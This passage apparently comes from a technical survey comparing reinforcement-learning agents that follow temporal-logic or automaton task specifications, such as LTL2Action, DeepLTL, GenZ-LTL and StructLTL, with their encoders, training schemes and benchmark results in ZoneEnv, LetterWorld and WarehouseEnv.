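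In a smaller experiment, Vaezipoor and colleagues tested their agent on new propositions. They represented each letter by a random three-number code, both on the map and in the formula, and trained the agent on 12 letters. On avoidance tasks with 12 new letters, its average return was 0.61, compared with −0.37 for random actions. The agent had apparently learned to match codes between the formula and the map, at least for formulas with a familiar structure.

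### The meaning of the operators, and tasks without end

Progression tracks exactly what remains to be done, but the policy still has to infer from the remaining formula what to do next. To the graph encoder, the until operator U is only a code and a position in a graph. The design doesn't build in the rule that the left side must hold until the right side does, so the network has to learn it from rewards. Jackermeier and colleagues consider this the main drawback of LTL2Action. The GRU agent illustrates the risk, since it had the same exact progression and still failed on most of the longest sequences.

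What the network learns also depends on which formulas it trains on. The avoidance grammar contains only ¬, ∧ and U, so an agent trained on it cannot learn what F or G means. Vaezipoor and colleagues leave for future work an encoder that captures the meaning of LTL in general, without relying on a given distribution of tasks.

The other drawback is that LTL2Action never gives a positive reward on infinite-horizon tasks, because it does so only when the formula progresses to true, and the formulas for these tasks never do. With G ¬yellow, the agent can be punished for entering yellow but never rewarded for avoiding it. With G F green, it gets neither reward nor punishment, because the formula stays the same whether or not the agent is in green. Vaezipoor and colleagues suggested giving a reward after a very large number of steps, such as a million, but did not try it.

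Patrolling would need more than a different reward, because G F blue ∧ G F green also stays the same after simplification, whatever the robot does. The policy's input therefore does not record which colour the robot visited last. A Büchi automaton for the same task can keep that record in its state.

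## Policies conditioned on an automaton

A network that takes an automaton as input doesn't have to learn what U, F or G means, because the translation has already turned these operators into states and arrows. How someone wrote the task also matters less, because a standard algorithm reduces any finite automaton to the smallest equivalent one, which is unique apart from the names of its states. When the robot reaches blue in the running task, for example, progression gives a long formula with a redundant second half. This formula's parse tree is very different from that of ¬yellow U green, but the two formulas have the same minimal automaton.

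The drawback of using an automaton is that it can be exponentially larger than the formula. A formula for visiting ten places in any order needs only ten short F clauses, but its automaton has 1,024 states, one for each of the 1,023 combinations of places left to visit and one accepting state.

### Tasks as sets of automata

Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2024) reduce this problem in *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* by representing a task as a set of finite automata that must all accept. The ten places then take ten two-state automata, or 20 states in all. They leave out "or" and "not", which they consider straightforward extensions. This approach saves states only when the task splits into separate conditions, so it doesn't help with a single long sequence. Finite automata can also express some finite-horizon tasks that LTL can't,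 such as toggling a light switch an even number of times.

A graph neural network turns the set of automata into a vector of 32 numbers, called an embedding. For the running task, its input graph looks like this:

- Each of the four automaton states is a node, marked as initial, accepting or rejecting where this applies.
- Each arrow between two states is also a node, with a code for the propositions that trigger it.
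- The edges run backwards, so that information flows from the end of the task to the start.
- An extra "AND" node receives messages from the initial state of every automaton in the set. Its final vector is the embedding of the whole task.

LTL2Action's encoder uses one fixed weight matrix for each type of edge. The encoder here is a graph attention network, which also computes how much weight each message gets. In every round, node v replaces its vector x_v by

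Σ α_vu W x_u, where α_vu = softmax over u of a · LeakyReLU(W′ x_v + W x_u).

The sum runs over the nodes u that send messages to v, including v itself. The network learns the matrices W and W′ and the vector a. LeakyReLU shrinks negative numbers. The weight of a message depends on the contents of both the sending and receiving nodes.

Information about green takes four rounds to reach the AND node, passing through "blue reached", the blue arrow and "start". Each further target in a sequence would add two rounds. The encoder uses eight rounds, so it covers the next four targets, like LTL2Action's encoder. After each environment step, the agent moves the initial state of each automaton along the arrow that matches what it just observed, then minimizes the automaton again. This brings later targets within range, as progression does for LTL2Action.

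### Pretraining on reach-avoid problems

Like Vaezipoor and colleagues, Yalcinkaya and colleagues first train the encoder in a dummy environment like LTLBootcamp. This requires a distribution of training automata, and there is no neutral way to choose one. They start by treating each arrow in an automaton as a small reach-avoid problem, in which the agent must trigger that arrow and, until then, avoid any symbol that leads to a third state. A path to the accepting state is a sequence of such problems.

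The sampler therefore begins with a random sequence. It draws the length from a geometric distribution, so short sequences are the most common. Each state gets at least one symbol to reach and one to avoid. The sampler then mutates the automaton several times, each time redirecting a randomly chosen arrow, and minimizes the result. Mutations create shortcuts, loops back to earlier states and ways to recover from a mistake. Yalcinkaya and colleagues call the results reach-avoid derived (RAD) automata. A training task consists of up to five of them, with at most ten states each. The running task is a reach-avoid sequence without mutations.

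After pretraining, the encoder is frozen and only the policy is trained, using PPO. In LetterWorld, this policy satisfied more than 95% of RAD tasks on average, whereas an agent without pretraining barely learned them. Training the encoder further made little difference with graph attention, but it clearly hurt performance with the type of encoder that LTL2Action uses. Freezing the encoder also cut training time in ZoneEnv from about 120 hours to about 70.

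### How far RAD embeddings generalize

In the dummy environment, the pretrained encoder solved at least about 90% of the tasks in every new class, and nearly all in most classes. The new classes included conjunctions of ten automata, twice as many as in training. Policies trained on RAD tasks in LetterWorld also satisfied reach-avoid sequences of up to ten targets more than 90% of the time, even though the end of such a sequence is initially out of the encoder's range. Their success rate fell most on conjunctions of several long sequences. In ZoneEnv, the policies handled ten short automata at once but did worse on sequences of five or more targets.

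Yalcinkaya and colleagues trained a policy with the pretrained RAD encoder, using only conjunctions of one-step reach-avoid tasks. The policy had never practised a task with two stages, yet it satisfied 90% of tasks from the full RAD distribution. The encoder had seen many multi-stage tasks in pretraining, and what it had learned about the order of stages was apparently enough for the policy.

On larger versions of Vaezipoor's avoidance and partially ordered tasks, the RAD policy did about as well as LTL2Action policies trained specifically on one of the two types, and sometimes better. This shows that, at least in LetterWorld, training on a broad distribution of automata can replace training on the specific task type. Because the two systems also differed in their encoders and pretraining tasks, the comparison can't establish whether automata are a better input than formulas. *Automata-Conditioned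 Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) later used the same distribution to train teams of agents.

### When two automata are the same task

This training does not guarantee that different tasks get different embeddings. If two tasks shared an embedding, the policy would receive the same input for both and could not distinguish them. *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Lauffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method that in theory prevents this.

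Their method relies on bisimulation, a way of matching the states of two automata. The matching must satisfy three conditions:

- The two initial states match.
- Matched states are both accepting, both rejecting or both neither.
- From any two matched states, every symbol leads to two states that also match.

Two automata are bisimilar if such a matching exists, so no sequence of events can reveal a difference between them. Suppose the automaton for the running task had two copies of the "blue reached" state, and each further visit to blue switched between them. Both copies would match the single state in the original, so the two automata would be bisimilar. The reverse task, green and then blue, is not bisimilar to the running task, because visiting blue and then green completes the running task, while the reverse task still requires another visit to blue.

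Training needs a measure of how different two tasks are as well as a yes or no. Let R(A, σ) be 1 if symbol σ completes the task of automaton A, −1 if it makes the task fail and 0 otherwise, and let A_σ be the automaton that remains afterwards. The distance between two automata is the solution of

d(A, B) = max over σ of [ |R(A, σ) − R(B, σ)| + γ d(A_σ, B_σ) ].

The distance is zero exactly when A and B are bisimilar. The later a difference can appear, the less it adds to the distance. If the second target of the running task were magenta instead of green, the two versions would behave identically until the robot reached blue, so the first possible difference in reward would be discounted once by γ.

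The encoder learns to embed automata so that the distances between their normalized embeddings satisfy this equation. Finding the maximum directly is hard, so a second network learns to pick the symbols that produce the largest difference. Both networks are trained together with PPO.

### What the theorem guarantees

Yalcinkaya and colleagues prove that an encoder maximizing their training objective gives two automata the same embedding if and only if they are bisimilar. The best policy using the embeddings is therefore as good as the best policy using the automata themselves, for every environment and labelling function. The proof covers a finite set of automata with a fixed maximum size, and assumes that the encoder has enough capacity to distinguish them all.

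The theorem thus ensures that the encoder loses no information the policy needs. It does not guarantee that the policy learner will find a good policy, and it gives no success probability for any formula. PPO is also not guaranteed to find the maximum of the encoder's objective. The theorem does not explain generalization, because a table that gave each minimal automaton its own random vector would satisfy the same condition, but a policy could learn nothing from those vectors about an automaton it had not seen in training.

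A second theorem shows that any algorithm that provably learns a near-optimal policy for an ordinary MDP, in a number of steps polynomial in the number of states, can also do so when the task is an automaton. But the number of states is then multiplied by the number of automata. With 12 letters and eight states besides "done" and "failed", there are 10⁹⁶ ways to draw the arrows, even if many of them describe the same task. The bound does not apply to ZoneEnv, whose positions are continuous.

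Yalcinkaya and colleagues trained the encoder on RAD automata with up to ten states. They then sampled further automata, including some with 11 to 20 states, and found no two different tasks with the same embedding. This test was lenient, because it counted embeddings as different if they were more than 10⁻⁸ apart, and a policy network may not be able to use such a small difference. Policy training provides better evidence. On reach-avoid tasks with three to six states, agents learned better with the new embeddings than with those from 2024.

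### Labelling each state with what remains to be done

Both kinds of embedding require the agent to build every automaton in full and are limited to finite-horizon tasks. SemLTL, by Abate and colleagues, removes both limits. It uses a recent translation from LTL to LDBAs that labels each state with up to two formulas. The main formula is what remains of the task after progression. The breakpoint formula tracks the current round of an obligation that recurs forever.

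The formula G F (green ∧ X green) requires the robot to spend two successive steps in green infinitely often. The main formula never changes. The breakpoint formula starts as F (green ∧ X green), and a step in green changes it to "green now, or F (green ∧ X green)". If the next step is also in green, the breakpoint formula becomes true, the agent earns a reward and the breakpoint formula resets. In the patrolling task from the previous section, the breakpoint formula likewise records which visit is still due.

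A label can be computed from the previous label and the latest assignment, so the agent constructs a state only when it gets there. It doesn't need the rest of the automaton to embed the state either, because the embedding consists of features calculated from the label:

- *Trueness* estimates how close a formula is to being satisfied. It treats each temporal part as an independent variable and gives the share of true-false combinations that make the formula true. F red ∧ F G yellow scores 1/4, as both parts must be true. After a visit to red, only F G yellow is left, which scores 1/2. The embedding records this change for every assignment that can occur, so the agent can see that red helps now and yellow doesn't yet.
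- *Propositional attention* estimates, for each pair of propositions, how much the second will matter once the first has occurred. In this example, yellow matters after red, and red no longer does.
- Measures of complexity, such as the height of the parse tree, help the agent choose between ε-transitions.

The second feature, propositional attention, counters myopia. Abate and colleagues tested it in a grid modelled on Vaezipoor's two rooms, with one-way conveyor belts in place of the locking doors. The agent learned the optimal policy with propositional attention but succeeded half the time without it.

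But the features don't capture the order of later steps, because propositional attention ignores it. By definition, they are identical at the start of "blue, then green, then magenta" and "blue, then magenta, then green", so the policy can't choose its first blue zone according to which colour comes second. An encoder that satisfied the bisimulation theorem would represent these two tasks differently.

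### Automata with a thousand states

Abate and colleagues compared SemLTL with LTL2Action and DeepLTL. DeepLTL builds the whole automaton and searches its accepting paths for the best one to follow. In the worst case, the number of paths grows with the factorial of the number of states, and an automaton with ten states has almost 10 million paths. They tested the methods in LetterWorld and in a harder version of ZoneEnv with eight colours and one zone of each colour.

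Besides small tasks from earlier papers, they created families of larger ones. Local safety tasks offer a choice of several sequences, each with its own things to avoid along the way. Global safety tasks are similar but have one thing to avoid throughout. Reactive tasks ask the agent to reach a goal, and to respond in a specified way whenever it touches a trigger. The table shows success rates, with "none" where DeepLTL failed to produce even one action in 600 seconds:

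| Environment and task | States in automaton | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | SemLTL | States SemLTL built |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, small | 9 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 4.1 |
| LetterWorld, local safety | 233 | 0.57 | none | 0.99 | 5.4 |
| LetterWorld, larger local safety | 753 | 0.42 | none | 0.99 | 5.6 |
| LetterWorld, global safety | 1,072 | 0.12 | none | 0.91 | 6.8 |
| LetterWorld, reactive | 300 | 0.74 | none | 1.00 | 2.8 |
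| ZoneEnv, small | 9 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 3.4 |
| ZoneEnv, local safety | 83 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 5.1 |
| ZoneEnv, global safety | 1,162 | 0.39 | none | 0.79 | 6.7 |
| ZoneEnv, reactive | 107 | 0.74 | none | 0.98 | 3.0 |

SemLTL's advantage over DeepLTL on these tasks is that it scales better. Where DeepLTL could finish its search, it did about as well as SemLTL or slightly better. The number of states alone doesn't determine whether the search finishes, since DeepLTL finished with 83 states on one ZoneEnv family but failed with 28 on a reactive one.

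The gap between SemLTL and LTL2Action is better evidence about the embedding, because on finite-horizon tasks both methods track the same progressed formula and differ in how they present it to the policy. In LetterWorld their training formulas also differed, but in ZoneEnv both trained on the same finite-horizon curriculum, and SemLTL still succeeded about twice as often on global safety.

The reactive results are less impressive than the size of the automata suggests. An agent can often satisfy a reactive task by going to the goal without touching any trigger. Each run built about three automaton states on average, which suggests that the agents mostly did this.

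For infinite-horizon tasks, Abate and colleagues counted visits to accepting states. In one family of ZoneEnv tasks, the robot must visit five colours in order and eventually stay in a given colour forever. SemLTL averaged 2,503 visits in episodes of up to 5,000 steps, compared with 914 for DeepLTL, whose results varied widely between training runs. On tasks with five reaction rules that apply forever, DeepLTL again ran out of time, although the automata had only 38 states on average. SemLTL completed between three and four accepting cycles per episode in both environments.

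## Policies conditioned on what to reach and what to avoid

If a search program first finds a path through the automaton, the policy only needs to know which assignments lead to the next state on the path and which to avoid until then. Four methods work this way, and they differ mainly in how much of the path the policy receives. GCRL-LTL and GenZ-LTL give it only the next subgoal, so it never receives an unfamiliar sequence of subgoals. DeepLTL and StructLTL also give it the later subgoals, so it can plan ahead.

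### A skill for each proposition

In *Instructing Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Agents with Temporal Logic Objectives*, Qiu, Mao and Zhu (2023) objected that earlier methods train on large samples of formulas but aren't guaranteed to generalize to formulas outside the training distribution. Their method, GCRL-LTL, instead trains a policy that takes a single proposition as its goal, such as "go to a yellow zone". For a new formula, it builds the Büchi automaton, picks a sequence of propositions by a weighted graph search, and pursues them one after another. In one of their examples, a robot has to go to one of two rooms in a maze and then to a third, and the search decides which of the two to visit. According to Jackermeier and Abate, GCRL-LTL was the first method that could carry out unseen infinite-horizon tasks.

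Jackermeier and Abate also criticize it on two counts. It is myopic, and its search ignores prohibitions, which GCRL-LTL considers only once the agent is already on its way. To demonstrate this, they arranged the zones in ZoneEnv so that one of two permitted targets was much safer to reach, and set the following task:

(¬blue U (green ∨ yellow)) ∧ F magenta

GCRL-LTL headed for green, ignored the blue zones, and succeeded in 9.2% of episodes. DeepLTL headed for yellow and succeeded in 79.6%. LTL2Action, which does no search but receives the whole remaining formula, succeeded in 50.2%. The layout was designed to expose the weakness, so these results show how severe it can be but don't measure how often it occurs.

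### From a path to a sequence

DeepLTL starts with a depth-first search from the current automaton state. The search follows every path to an accepting state and continues until the path returns to a state it has already visited. Such a path ends in an accepting cycle, which the agent could repeat forever. For a finite-horizon task, the cycle is the loop at "done".

If the path visits the states q₁, q₂ and so on, each step i has one set of assignments to reach and one to avoid:

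A⁺ᵢ = { a : δ(qᵢ, a) = qᵢ₊₁ }

A⁻ᵢ = { a : δ(qᵢ, a) is neither qᵢ₊₁ nor qᵢ }

The list of these pairs is a reach-avoid sequence, like those from which the RAD automata are derived. In the running task, only one path leads to acceptance, and its sequence sorts the five possible assignments as follows:

| Automaton state | To reach | To avoid | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | {blue} | {yellow} | {green}, {magenta}, ∅ |
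| Blue reached | {green} | {yellow} | {blue}, {magenta}, ∅ |
| Done | all five | none | none |

The last row repeats forever, so DeepLTL cuts the sequence off after a fixed number of visits to an accepting state.

Taken literally, the definition of A⁻ᵢ forbids some assignments that would help complete the task. For example, one path for F blue ∧ F green visits blue first. Entering green before blue leads to a state that isn't on this path, so the definition forbids it, even though it would complete half the task. Jackermeier and Abate therefore treat an assignment as forbidden only if it would lower the expected return by at least 0.4.

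A network then turns the sequence into a vector. Each assignment a has a learned vector φ(a), and a set A of assignments has the encoding

e_A = ρ( Σ φ(a) ), summed over all a in A,

where ρ is a small neural network. This design, known as DeepSets, gives the same result whatever the order of the assignments. The encodings of A⁺ᵢ and A⁻ᵢ together represent one step. A recurrent network (a GRU) processes the steps from last to first, because the earliest subgoals matter most for what the agent does now. In the running task, it processes "done", then "green without yellow" and finally "blue without yellow". The resulting vector still contains information about green, so the policy can learn to choose a blue zone that is close to a green one. Replacing the GRU with a small transformer, which had over five times as many parameters, made the results worse on all six ZoneEnv formulas tested.

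### Training without formulas

DeepLTL trains its agent on random reach-avoid sequences, one per episode, rather than on formulas. The agent receives a reward of 1 for completing the sequence and −1 for making a forbidden assignment true, and either event ends the episode. The sequences become harder as the agent improves. In LetterWorld, the first stage has one letter to reach and one to avoid, and the last has three steps, each with up to two letters to reach and up to three to avoid. In ZoneEnv, reach-avoid sequences have at most two steps, and later stages add tasks that require the robot to stay in a zone of a given colour. Without this curriculum, agents in LetterWorld learned more slowly and their results varied more between runs.

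For a new formula, DeepLTL extracts all the sequences from the automaton and evaluates each with the learned value function V(s, σ). It follows the sequence σ with the highest value until the automaton changes state, then chooses again. Since a violation gives a reward of −1, the value is at most the discounted probability of completing the sequence. Both the risk of violation and distance lower this value, which is why DeepLTL chose yellow in the test above.

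Many unseen formulas turn into sequences of a familiar kind. The running task has only two steps before "done", each with one colour to reach and one to avoid, which is exactly what the agent practises in ZoneEnv. The table shows results for some of the formulas that Jackermeier and Abate used as tests, with the success rate followed by the average number of steps in successful episodes:

| Environment and formula | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
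|---|---|---|---|
| ZoneEnv: ¬green U ((blue ∨ magenta) ∧ (¬green U yellow)) | 0.66, 293 | 0.85, 291 | 0.91, 187 |
| ZoneEnv: F blue ∧ (¬blue U (green ∧ F yellow)) | 0.14, 417 | 0.85, 451 | 0.91, 300 |
| ZoneEnv: F (blue ∨ green) ∧ F yellow ∧ F magenta | 0.67, 414 | 0.89, 450 | 0.96, 260 |
| LetterWorld: ¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U (d ∧ (¬e U f)))) | 0.72, 29 | 0.82, 15 | 0.97, 12 |
| LetterWorld: ((a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ d) → F (e ∧ F (f ∧ F g))) U (h ∧ F i) | 0.44, 32 | 1.00, 26 | 1.00, 9 |

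DeepLTL improves on GCRL-LTL more in the number of steps it takes than in its success rate. On the last formula, both always succeed, but GCRL-LTL takes almost three times as many steps. The formula requires e, f and g only if the agent touches one of the first four letters before it reaches h, so an agent that avoids those four has much less to do.

DeepLTL also compares well with the RAD embeddings by Yalcinkaya and colleagues. On small automata, the two had similar success rates, but DeepLTL needed about a third fewer steps. On two tasks whose automata have 15 and 19 states, DeepLTL succeeded more than 90% of the time, compared with about 65% for the RAD policy. A short formula can be harder than one with a large automaton. DeepLTL succeeded 98% of the time on a LetterWorld formula whose automaton has 656 states, but only 82% of the time when it had to avoid five letters on the way to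 a sixth and then reach a seventh.

On the patrolling task G F blue ∧ G F green, DeepLTL completed 4.2 rounds per episode, compared with 3.1 for GCRL-LTL. When the robot had to reach blue and stay there forever, DeepLTL stayed for an average of 563 steps and GCRL-LTL stayed for 266.

### The case for one subgoal at a time

DeepLTL generalizes to new formulas as long as their sequences resemble those it trained on. *One Subgoal at a Time* argues that this is its weakness, because longer tasks produce sequences unlike any in training. The paper's method, GenZ-LTL, gives the policy only the current subgoal, which is one assignment to reach and a set of assignments to avoid. With four colours, there are 4 × 2³ = 32 such subgoals, so the agent can practise all of them. If each subgoal could follow any other, there would be about a thousand sequences of two subgoals and a million sequences of four.

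Training is also simpler because it needs neither sampled formulas nor a curriculum. The agent gets a random subgoal, then another each time it completes one, until it violates a subgoal or runs out of time.

*One Subgoal at a Time* acknowledges that GenZ-LTL is as myopic as GCRL-LTL, but GenZ-LTL differs in how it treats prohibitions. DeepLTL's penalty of −1 doesn't rule out violations, since a policy can accept some risk to reach its goal sooner. Suppose a direct route to blue takes 100 steps and has a 5% chance of touching yellow halfway, while a detour takes 200 steps and is safe. With γ = 0.998, the direct route has an expected return of about 0.95 × 0.82 − 0.05 × 0.90 ≈ 0.73, compared with 0.67 for the detour, so a policy that maximizes return takes the direct route.

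GenZ-LTL instead makes avoidance a constraint. A function h(s) is positive if state s violates the current prohibition, and zero or negative otherwise. The reachability value V_h(s) is the largest value of h on the agent's run from s onwards. It is a maximum rather than a sum, so one violation is enough to make it positive, however well the rest of the run goes. The objective has two parts:

- From states where some policy can keep V_h at or below zero, maximize the return among the policies that do so.
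- From all other states, where a violation is unavoidable, make V_h as small as possible.

The agent doesn't know in advance which states are which, so the algorithm subtracts a penalty from the policy's objective, equal to the predicted violation V_h(s) times a learned multiplier λ(s). The multiplier grows in states where the policy breaks the constraint. When several subgoals would advance the task, the agent picks the one with the highest V_r(s) − λ(s) V_h(s), where V_r is the ordinary value function, so safety also affects which path it takes. The constraint is hard only in the mathematical objective. The trained networks approximate it and don't guarantee that the agent will never violate it.

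### Removing the colours from the observation

GenZ-LTL also simplifies what the agent observes. Once the subgoal is fixed, a zone's colour matters only because it determines whether the robot should reach, avoid or ignore the zone. ZoneEnv provides four sets of lidar readings, one per colour. GenZ-LTL therefore passes on the set for the target colour and merges those for all forbidden colours into a second set, which keeps the reading of the nearest forbidden zone in each direction. This reduces the observation from 69 numbers to 37: 16 for the target, 16 for the forbidden zones and five for the robot's own motion.

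At the start of the running task, the blue readings go into the "reach" slot and the yellow ones into the "avoid" slot. After the robot visits blue, the green readings replace the blue ones. The policy only has to learn to reach whatever is in the "reach" slot without touching whatever is in the "avoid" slot. However, while the robot is looking for blue, it has no information about where green is, so it can't take green's location into account when choosing a blue zone, even if the policy knows that green comes next.

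The reduction requires three things of the environment:

- The observation must split into a part that has nothing to do with the propositions and a separate part for each assignment.
- Identical sensors must produce these separate parts, apart from a known difference such as a rotation.
- The designer must supply a rule for merging several prohibitions, such as taking the shortest distance in each direction.

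ZoneEnv meets all three conditions, but Jackermeier and colleagues could not apply the reduction in WarehouseEnv, a new environment in which an agent carries crates and vases between regions. The agent receives lidar readings for the objects but only directions for the regions, so the parts of the observation are not identical.

### Subgoals that can't be reached

An agent can satisfy the formula ¬yellow U ((blue ∧ green) ∨ magenta) by reaching blue and green at once or by reaching magenta, as long as it avoids yellow until then. The first option is impossible in ZoneEnv because blue and green zones never overlap. An agent may still try it first if blue and green are closer than magenta, and DeepLTL and the other baselines usually got stuck doing so.

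GenZ-LTL gives up on a subgoal after a time limit set somewhat above the longest time the trained policy needed for any subgoal at the end of training. It then tries the best remaining subgoal. Switching does not violate the specification, because the agent has respected the prohibitions during its first attempt. If no subgoals are left, GenZ-LTL reports failure. *One Subgoal at a Time* notes that the task may still have been possible, since an earlier greedy choice can make the solution unreachable.

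### Success and violation rates

In ZoneEnv, GenZ-LTL succeeded on 99% of episodes with four formulas from the DeepLTL paper, compared with 91% for DeepLTL. But GenZ-LTL took 255 steps on average and DeepLTL took 220, which is consistent with a myopic agent choosing worse routes. On four longer formulas, GenZ-LTL succeeded on 98% of episodes, while DeepLTL fell to 87% and GCRL-LTL to 70%. GenZ-LTL was also faster on these, averaging 409 steps to DeepLTL's 505. *One Subgoal at a Time* attributes the difference to DeepLTL's training, which probably covered the sequences in the shorter formulas but not those in the longer ones.

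Some of GenZ-LTL's lead in LetterWorld may come from the way the tests were run. On four formulas that both papers used, DeepLTL succeeded 97–100% of the time in its own paper but only 81–91% in the later one. Hardly any of the failures in the later tests were violations, so the agent mostly ran out of time. One possible reason is that these tests made every policy deterministic. An agent that always takes the same action in the same situation can go round in circles in a grid where nothing else moves. In ZoneEnv, the two papers' figures for DeepLTL agree to within two percentage points.

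The strongest evidence for the safety constraint comes from infinite-horizon tasks, where the agent has to keep avoiding something while it works. The tests in ZoneEnv ran for 10,000 steps, ten times the length of a training episode. The table gives the share of episodes with a violation:

| Task | GenZ-LTL | DeepLTL | GCRL-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol blue and green, never touch yellow or magenta | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
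| Patrol blue, yellow and green, never touch magenta | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Reach yellow and stay there, never touch another colour | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

On the first task, GenZ-LTL completed 55 rounds in the episodes without a violation, compared with 30 for each of the other two, so it did not avoid violations by moving cautiously. In LetterWorld, it had no violations on three similar tasks, while DeepLTL had violation rates of 4% to 9%.

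Even so, a 0.07 probability of failing within 10,000 steps is high for a task that requires the agent to stay safe forever. If the risk per step were constant and the same in every layout, the agent would stay safe for 100,000 steps with probability 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.48.

GenZ-LTL differs from DeepLTL in its single subgoal, its constraint and its reduced observation, so these results don't show that a single subgoal is better in itself. In a separate test in *One Subgoal at a Time*, the forbidden zone lay directly between the robot and its target. GenZ-LTL was safer than DeepLTL even without the reduced observation, and safer still with it. But Jackermeier and colleagues later found that on five ordinary tasks, GenZ-LTL without the reduced observation succeeded 91% of the time on average, compared with 92% for DeepLTL and 96% for the full version of GenZ-LTL. The reduced observation, rather than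 the single subgoal, seems to account for most of the higher success rate.

### Formulas as subgoals, and attention to later ones

StructLTL, by Jackermeier and colleagues, keeps DeepLTL's search and its sequences but changes how the policy represents them. DeepLTL has a separate vector for every assignment, which becomes a problem when many propositions can be true together. In WarehouseEnv, the agent can carry a crate, a vase, both or neither, and can be in region A, in region B, at the door or in none of these. If the regions don't overlap, that makes 16 assignments, and DeepLTL has to list the eight that include carrying a crate to represent "pick up a crate".

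StructLTL replaces each set with the shortest equivalent Boolean formula, here "crate". Suppose that any combination of a, b, c and d can occur, and that the assignments to reach are {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d}. These are exactly the assignments in which a is true and c is false, so the formula is a ∧ ¬c. Quine–McCluskey, a standard algorithm from circuit design, finds such formulas. It needs a list of the assignments that can occur in the environment, and it can ignore all others. In the running task, the sequence becomes "reach blue, avoid yellow" and then "reach green, avoid yellow".

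The algorithm always returns a disjunction of conjunctions, and the network has the same structure. Each proposition has a learned vector, which a learned linear layer modifies if the proposition is negated. The network adds the vectors within each conjunction and transforms the sum, then adds the results across the disjunction and transforms that sum. An agent that has learned about "crate" and "region A" separately can therefore combine them for "crate ∧ region A". Where a subgoal offers alternatives, such as blue or magenta, StructLTL makes a separate sequence for each and uses the value function to choose between them, while DeepLTL gives the policy both alternatives at once.

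For the later subgoals, StructLTL uses attention instead of a recurrent network. Let zᵢ be the vector for step i, which covers both what to reach and what to avoid. The first step is compared with every step in the sequence, and step i gets a weight proportional to

exp( q · kᵢ / √d − m (i − 1) ),

where the query q is a learned projection of z₁, the key kᵢ is a learned projection of zᵢ, and d is their length. The weighted sum of the steps, after further projections, is added to z₁. So the current subgoal always remains the basis of the policy's input, and later subgoals only modify it.

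The constant m determines how quickly later steps lose influence. In ZoneEnv, m is 0.5, so each step would have about 61% of the weight of the one before if the steps were otherwise equal. In WarehouseEnv, m is 5 and the figure is less than 1%, so the policy looks ahead only if the learned match between two steps is strong enough to outweigh the penalty. The designer's choice of m for each environment thus partly determines how far StructLTL looks ahead.

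### When one zone removes another

In the ordinary ZoneEnv, a poor choice of subgoal delays the robot but rarely makes the task impossible. Jackermeier and colleagues changed this in a variant called ZoneEnv-NM (for "non-myopic"), which has red and purple zones in place of blue and magenta. When the robot first enters a purple zone, all green zones disappear for the rest of the episode. If a task requires both green and purple, the robot must visit green first. The formula doesn't specify this order, so the robot has to learn it from experience.

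The table shows the success rates. The last column is a calculation for comparison. It assumes an agent that picks at random among the colours that would advance the task and makes no other mistakes:

| Task | GenZ-LTL | DeepLTL | StructLTL | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F (green ∧ (¬red U yellow)) ∧ F purple | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| F (yellow ∨ purple ∨ red) ∧ (¬yellow U green) | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
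| F purple ∧ F green ∧ F yellow ∧ F red | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| (¬red U (yellow ∧ F green)) ∧ F purple | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| F purple ∧ F (red ∧ F (yellow ∧ (¬red U green))) | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.13 |

GenZ-LTL's results are almost exactly what random choice would give. It is very good at reaching each zone, but it treats purple like any other subgoal and, in a random layout, chooses it about half the time. In the last task, the robot has to pass up purple three times, once each before red, yellow and green, so its chance of success is ½ × ½ × ½ ≈ 0.13. More training would not help, because the policy and value function get no information that green is still to come. More time would not help either, because the green zones don't come back.

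DeepLTL and StructLTL do much better because their value functions cover the whole sequence. The agents can learn that a sequence with purple before green never earns a reward, and choose the other order. DeepLTL's results on the last two tasks varied widely between training runs, so it did not learn this reliably. LTL2Action receives the entire remaining formula but succeeded in only 28% of episodes on the first task, so access to later subgoals is not enough unless the policy also learns to use them.

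To isolate the effect of looking ahead, Jackermeier and colleagues also trained a version of StructLTL that receives only the first subgoal and is otherwise unchanged. It learned quickly at first but levelled off below the full version. A version with a recurrent network instead of attention ended up between the two.

These experiments show that a myopic agent can fail badly, but they use an environment built to expose that failure. In the ordinary ZoneEnv, GenZ-LTL had the best success rates. A user who knows about the effect of purple could also help GenZ-LTL by adding ¬purple U green to the formula, so that the robot must avoid purple until it reaches green. Looking ahead is most valuable when an early subgoal can rule out a later one and the specification doesn't account for this.

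Unfamiliar sequences also seem to be less of a risk than GenZ-LTL's results against DeepLTL suggested. StructLTL trained on reach-avoid sequences of at most two steps, yet it outperformed both methods on tasks up to twelve steps deep.

### Where StructLTL does not win

The benefit of Boolean formulas is clearest in WarehouseEnv. On its five most complex finite-horizon tasks, StructLTL succeeded in 84–97% of episodes and DeepLTL in 52–67%. In one of these tasks, the agent must pick up a crate and put it down in region B without dropping it on the way. StructLTL succeeded in 95% of episodes on this task, DeepLTL in 67% and GenZ-LTL in 6%. But GenZ-LTL had to run without its reduced observation here, so its result is not a test of the full method.

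On other tasks, StructLTL came second or third:

- *Avoiding both objects.* The agent must not pick up a crate or a vase before reaching region A, and must then go to the door and to region B. GenZ-LTL succeeded in 93% of episodes, DeepLTL in 88% and StructLTL in 80%.
- *Patrolling three colours.* In ZoneEnv-NM, GenZ-LTL completed 4.4 rounds of red, green and yellow per episode and StructLTL 3.1.
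- *Carrying an object forever.* In a WarehouseEnv task where the agent must eventually hold a crate or a vase for good, DeepLTL averaged 784 accepting visits and StructLTL 577, though both results were very uncertain.
- *Two short tasks in ZoneEnv-NM.* GenZ-LTL succeeded in 99% and 100% of episodes, and StructLTL in 98% of both.

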